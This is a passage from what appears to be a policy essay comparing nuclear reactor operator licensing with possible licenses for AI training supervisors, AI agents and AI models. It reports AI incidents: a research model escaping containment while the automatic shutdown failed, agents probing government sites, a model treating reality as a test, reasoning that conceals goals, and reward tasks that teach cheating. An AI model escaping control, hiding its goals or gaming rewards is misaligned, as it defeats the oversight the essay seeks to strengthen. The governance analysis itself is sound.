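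Model licensing applies to the product. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until tests have satisfied a regulator that it is safe. Salvador bases this on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new type of airplane. The manufacturer and the agency agree on tests, which the manufacturer carries out on prototypes, on the ground and in the air. For AI, Salvador wants some approvals to come before training, because a trained model is essentially a computer file, and a thief who copies it gets nearly everything the developer paid for, even if the developer never releases it.

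The same agency also licenses pilots, which is the part of aviation law that Sharma cites. Type approval covers an airplane's design and a license covers a pilot's competence to fly, so neither can replace the other.

| | License for a person | License for a company | Approval of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent in reactor law | Operator's license | Plant license | Design certification |
| What the regulator checks | Competence, conduct and sometimes health | Security, risk management and internal controls | Test results for one system |
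| Who bears the penalty | The person, who may lose their livelihood | The company and its owners | The developer, which cannot release the model |
| What it can miss | Decisions by executives, weak security | An incompetent employee, a company below the threshold | Later changes, theft, combinations with other systems |
| Main proposals | Sharma, NSPE, NiFhaolain and colleagues | ControlAI, Ball and Ramakrishnan (without requiring a license) | *Certified Safe* |

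The case for personal licenses depends partly on who can be held responsible for a failure. NiFhaolain and colleagues argue that corporations exist largely to shield people from personal liability, so fining a company may change nobody's behavior. But Hadley points out that a single developer is seldom to blame when an AI system fails. A personal license is therefore most useful where one identifiable person makes an important decision, such as approving a release. It is less useful for work that hundreds of engineers share, and will become even less useful as developers automate more of their own research.

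Legal limits also differ. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that Congress could probably require approval before a company trains or releases a model. They think the First Amendment's protection of speech likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Even if it covered more, they expect courts to accept an approval process with proper procedural safeguards. They see a bigger obstacle in federal rulemaking, which is slow compared with AI development. An agency would also need new authority from Congress before it could begin.

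Personal licenses could raise their own free-speech problem. In the 1990s the federal government required Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, to get a license before publishing it. A federal district court sided with Bernstein and treated the code as speech. The case does not bind courts today, but it suggests that a license to build commercial products, such as the one Sharma proposes, would be easier to defend than a license to write or publish AI research.

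### What has become law

None of the proposals to license AI builders, overseers or users has become law, and neither has ControlAI's training license. In 2024 California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety plans for the most heavily trained models but not a license. In September 2025 the state enacted Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a computing threshold, so coverage depends on both the company and the model. A company does not need the state's permission to train or release a model.

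China's rules impose more control before release. *The AI Driver's Licence* notes that they include algorithm registration and security assessments, and that users must register under their real names. Real-name registration lets the government identify users, but it does not test whether they are competent.

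## Which parts of reactor operator licensing would work for AI?

Part 55 works because of how reactors are built and run. The controls are few and known, and operators can study one plant in depth. A simulator can reproduce that plant, written procedures cover many of its faults, the crew has authority to shut it down, and locked doors keep everyone else out. AI in late 2026 has some of these features, mostly inside the companies that train the largest models.

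### Reactors and AI training compared

The closest match to operating a reactor is conducting a frontier training run, the process that produces one of the most capable models. A few commands matter most: starting or resuming the run, giving it more computing power, changing what the model is rewarded for, and connecting the model to software tools or the internet. A company can list those commands and record who issues them.

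Reading the instruments would be harder for an AI operator. A reactor crew can compare the power level with a limit, but no single number shows how dangerous a model is becoming. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that such reasoning does not always reveal a model's actual goals. The written reasoning could mislead a supervisor as the valve light misled the crew at Three Mile Island.

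A reactor operator can spend a career learning one plant, but AI models change much faster. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described its Astra model as upcoming. By November 17, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from the research group Epoch AI, reported results for Astra's successor. At that pace, eight or more models could come out during one 24-month requalification cycle. The software around the models also changes quickly, and people write little of it. Infobae's October article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* attributes the 90% figure to Anthropic's own securities filing.

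An examiner could test longer-lasting knowledge, such as how the monitoring works, how to stop a run by hand, and how models learn to score well without doing their tasks as intended. Part 55 of the Code of Federal Regulations already requires reactor operators to keep up with changes to the plant's design and procedures. For AI, a major change to the system should require a new test.

Engineers can check a reactor simulator against the real plant. An AI company could build an accurate copy of its monitoring console and replay past incidents on it, so that staff could practice reading alerts and stopping a run. But the copy could not reproduce what the next model will do. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its evaluations had missed unwanted behavior in a model built to work alone for long periods, and concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything.

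A model may also act differently if it treats its surroundings as a simulation. As Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model kept treating the live internet as part of a simulated test, despite evidence that it was real.

AI companies have begun to write procedures for abnormal events. Under one that OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, which rightly puts the burden of proof on the case for continuing.

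On September 20, an OpenAI research model got out of its restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and about two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. Reactor operators must regularly review every abnormal and emergency procedure, and they practice with automatic controls that have failed. AI staff could do a similar drill, in which the alarm sounds, the automatic shutdown fails, and the candidate has to stop the run by hand.

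Someone at OpenAI clearly had the power to stop that run, but no outside rule determines who may stop or restart one. OpenAI then paused training for the second time in three months and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported experts' doubts about whether OpenAI had properly put in place a safeguard its own policy required. No American agency approves these procedures in advance or examines the people who carry them out.

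Licensing also requires a way to keep unlicensed people out. A company can restrict access to its training clusters much as a plant restricts access to its control room, and few organizations have enough chips to train a frontier model. But once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run or retrain it, so a license to run powerful models would be very hard to enforce against people who download them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models.

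### An illustrative license for a training supervisor

The person who authorizes and supervises a frontier training run is therefore the best candidate for a license modeled on Part 55. The table contains a draft of such a license, but it is only an illustration, and a regulator would have to test the numbers.

| Subject | Part 55 | Draft license for a training supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Equipment that directly affects reactivity or power | Commands that start, resume or enlarge a run, change its rewards, or widen the model's access to tools and networks |
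| Who needs a license | Anyone who works the controls or directs those who do | Anyone who approves these commands, even if an AI agent carries them out |
| Trainees | May work the controls while a license holder is present and directing them | The same |
| Scope | One facility and the controls that the license names | One company's training system, up to a stated amount of computing power |
| Experience | Five significant control manipulations | Five supervised exercises, including a start, a manual stop, a return to an earlier saved version, and a response to an alert |
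| Examination | Written examination and operating test | Written examination on the company's monitoring, security limits and procedures, and a practical test with replayed incidents |
| Simulator | Must match the latest fuel load when trainees use it for the five manipulations | Must match the current monitoring and shutdown software |
| Active status | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter | The same number of shifts supervising live runs |
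| Requalification | Operating test every year, written examination in each cycle of up to 24 months | Both tests before each new generation of models, and at least every six months |
| Expiry | Six years, or when the job ends | Two years, or when the job ends |
| Discipline | False statements, willful violations, hazardous conduct | The same, including silencing an alert or restarting a run without resolving it |

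The draft leaves out the medical examination because a colleague could take over if a supervisor fell ill. A ban on working while drunk would still make sense.

The examination would be the hardest part to write. A regulator could easily grade answers about shutdown commands and access rules. Questions about whether a strange result halfway through training justifies stopping would be harder to grade, because experts might disagree. For those questions, an examiner could grade how the candidate reached a decision, for example whether they stopped the run when they could not rule out a breach.

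The license would also need to be paired with a rule, like 10 CFR 50.54 for power plants, requiring the company to keep a licensed supervisor on duty throughout every run. The supervisor could stop the run without permission, and nobody could restart it without a license holder's approval.

### Which AI roles resemble the senior operator?

The training supervisor is more like a senior operator than an operator, because the job is to direct the work and decide when it must stop. But while a senior operator directs people who have passed federal tests, a training supervisor increasingly directs AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little help. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Nobody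 can follow dozens of agents as closely as a license holder must watch a trainee at the controls.

Someone who supervises a team of agents on ordinary software projects also directs others, but usually cannot start a frontier training run. How much that person controls depends on how the company has set up the agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five roles for an agent's user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats the choice of role as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. An employee could go from approving an agent's actions to only watching them because someone changed a setting, so a regulator would learn little from a license tied to a job title.

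*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) raises the related problem that a professional license cannot state what it certifies when its holder did not originate the work. Its suggestions include making the holder strictly liable for any AI work they sign, and certifying the workflow. Certifying the workflow suits agent teams better, because permissions, logs and approval steps determine what a supervisor can catch. A personal license would make sense if the agents could reach something dangerous, such as the controls of a training run.

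Ordinary users of personal agents have much less control over the technology. They can tell the agent what to buy or whom to email, and choose which accounts it may use, but they cannot change how the company trains the model. There are also far too many users to license. In October, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent in a month and a half. The NRC licenses only a few thousand reactor operators. Spending limits and a confirmation step before each payment would protect most users better than an examination.

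### A language model takes the written examination

Some people would license the AI system itself. Hwang, Lee and Alam's July 2026 study, *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, gives an idea of how a model might do on a reactor operator's test. They tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model that can run on a single workstation. They wanted a model that a plant could run itself, because power companies are often not allowed to send plant documents to outside servers.

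The questions came from the Generic Fundamentals Examination, the separate test of reactor theory, components and thermodynamics that the NRC discontinued in 2022. Hwang and colleagues used every March exam from 2015 to 2021, seven for each of the two main American reactor types. Each exam had 50 multiple-choice questions with four options. After they removed three questions that the NRC had deleted, 697 remained, about a fifth of them with diagrams. To pass an exam, the model had to score at least 80 percent without rounding up, as human candidates had to.

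The researchers compared eight set-ups. The model answered unaided in some, while in others a search program gave it up to four passages from Department of Energy handbooks, which the researchers had divided either into equal-length pieces or by section. They also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question banks, for which a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written step-by-step explanations of the answers. In two set-ups, the training examples also included handbook passages.

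| Model | Handbook passages during the test | Correct answers | Papers passed, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 51.94% | 0 |
| Original | Equal length | 62.27% | 0 |
| Original | By section | 64.56% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 75.61% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned | Equal length | 79.77% | 8 |
| Fine-tuned | By section | 77.62% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages | Equal length | 77.47% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages | By section | 75.47% | 4 |

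The 95 percent confidence interval for the best set-up runs from 76.6 to 82.6 percent, so its overall accuracy could be above or below the pass mark. The set-up answered 82.5 percent of the text questions correctly but only 68.4 percent of those with diagrams. Some test questions closely resembled the training questions, but removing 93 of the most similar unmatched ones barely changed the overall score.

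Gemma is much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which would very likely do better. But even a perfect score would leave most of what the license requires untested. These exam papers had no questions about a particular plant, its operating limits or its emergency procedures. There was also no operating test, so a candidate never had to notice a fault, work with a crew or act under time pressure. The operators at Three Mile Island had passed a fuller examination than this one. Hwang and colleagues recommend using such a model only as an assistant to a licensed operator.

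Passing a written exam may also be weaker evidence of a model's knowledge than of a person's. An examiner who asks 50 questions assumes that a candidate who does well on them knows the rest of the subject about equally well. On one 2015 exam, the best set-up scored 11 points below its average for that reactor type, while the original model scored less than four points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the training questions had covered that exam's topics poorly. An examiner who saw only the good results would have missed this gap.

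### Licensing an AI as an operator

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) considers whether regulators should certify AI as software or as an operator, and favors software standards for the near term. Copies of a model share the same flaws, whereas human operators differ from one another and are unlikely to all make the same mistake. However, a regulator can test one model far more thoroughly than it could test thousands of people. The paper's AI reliability figures are now out of date, but this argument still applies.

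The most detailed proposals come from medicine. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) asks whether it is time to license AI, citing a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval. According to a summary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the proposal includes suspending or revoking a model's license and keeping a public database of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for higher-risk work, and the developer would become liable as the AI gained autonomy.

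In another Penn LDI article, Bergman describes a process that looks much like Part 55. The AI would first have to match or beat the median human score on all three parts of the American medical licensing examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed its work. It would get a license only after that, limited to certain tasks in one setting and renewable every year or two. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents may need something like an occupational license to manage critical infrastructure.

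The supervised period would cover some of what a written test misses. But unlike a person's license, the model's license would in practice be product approval with a practical test added. Suspending it could remove the model from many plants on the same day, rather than one person from a crew. The developer would bear the loss, since a model has no livelihood to protect. Congress would probably have to change the law before a model could be licensed, because the Atomic Energy Act defines a reactor operator as an individual.

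Reactor control researchers tend to favor a smaller role for AI. *NuHF Claw* (2026) argues that giving an AI agent unrestricted authority in a control room would violate defense in depth, the principle that a plant should have several layers of protection. *GURU* (2026) proposes a system for small reactors with no crew on site, in which a learned model suggests adjustments that take effect only if they pass a check by a validated physics model. A person off site could still intervene or shut the reactor down. AI has already reached American plants in an advisory role, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026).

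### Objections to licensing training supervisors

Much of the harm may begin in design, before a supervisor can act. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of their recent problems to their reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. A badly designed task can teach a model to cheat, and licensing the person who starts the run would not fix the task. But unlike a reactor operator, who takes over a finished plant, a training supervisor is present while the model is being trained and could refuse to start until someone had tested the tasks. No one person could check them all, so a regulator would also have to inspect how the company reviews them.

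Employers could also overrule a license holder, and they would be under great financial pressure to do so. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in the summer, both were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Copying Part 55's expiry rule would make this worse, because an AI company could end the license of a supervisor who had stopped an expensive run. A better rule would require the company to explain any decision to end a license to the regulator, and to report every time a manager reversed a stop. Another nuclear regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids employers from retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns, and an AI law could do the same.

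It would be harder to prevent companies from blaming the license holder. A company might have blamed a supervisor on duty on September 20 for the delay, even though the automatic shutdown had failed. Investigators would have to separate the person's mistakes from the company's, and the regulator would need the power to penalize both, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

Human action may also matter less as automatic defenses improve. An agent can do damage in seconds, while OpenAI's procedure gives staff half an hour just to assess an alert. Anthropic has built a tool that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and then alerts a person. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If these defenses become reliable, the supervisor's examination results will matter much less.

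A regulator could stop requiring individual licenses once a company passed a test like Part 53's for self-reliant plants. OpenAI would have failed that test in September because a person had to stop the run. An AI company should also have to show that its controls still work when a model tries to get around them. Part 53 does not require this because reactors do not try to get around their safety systems.
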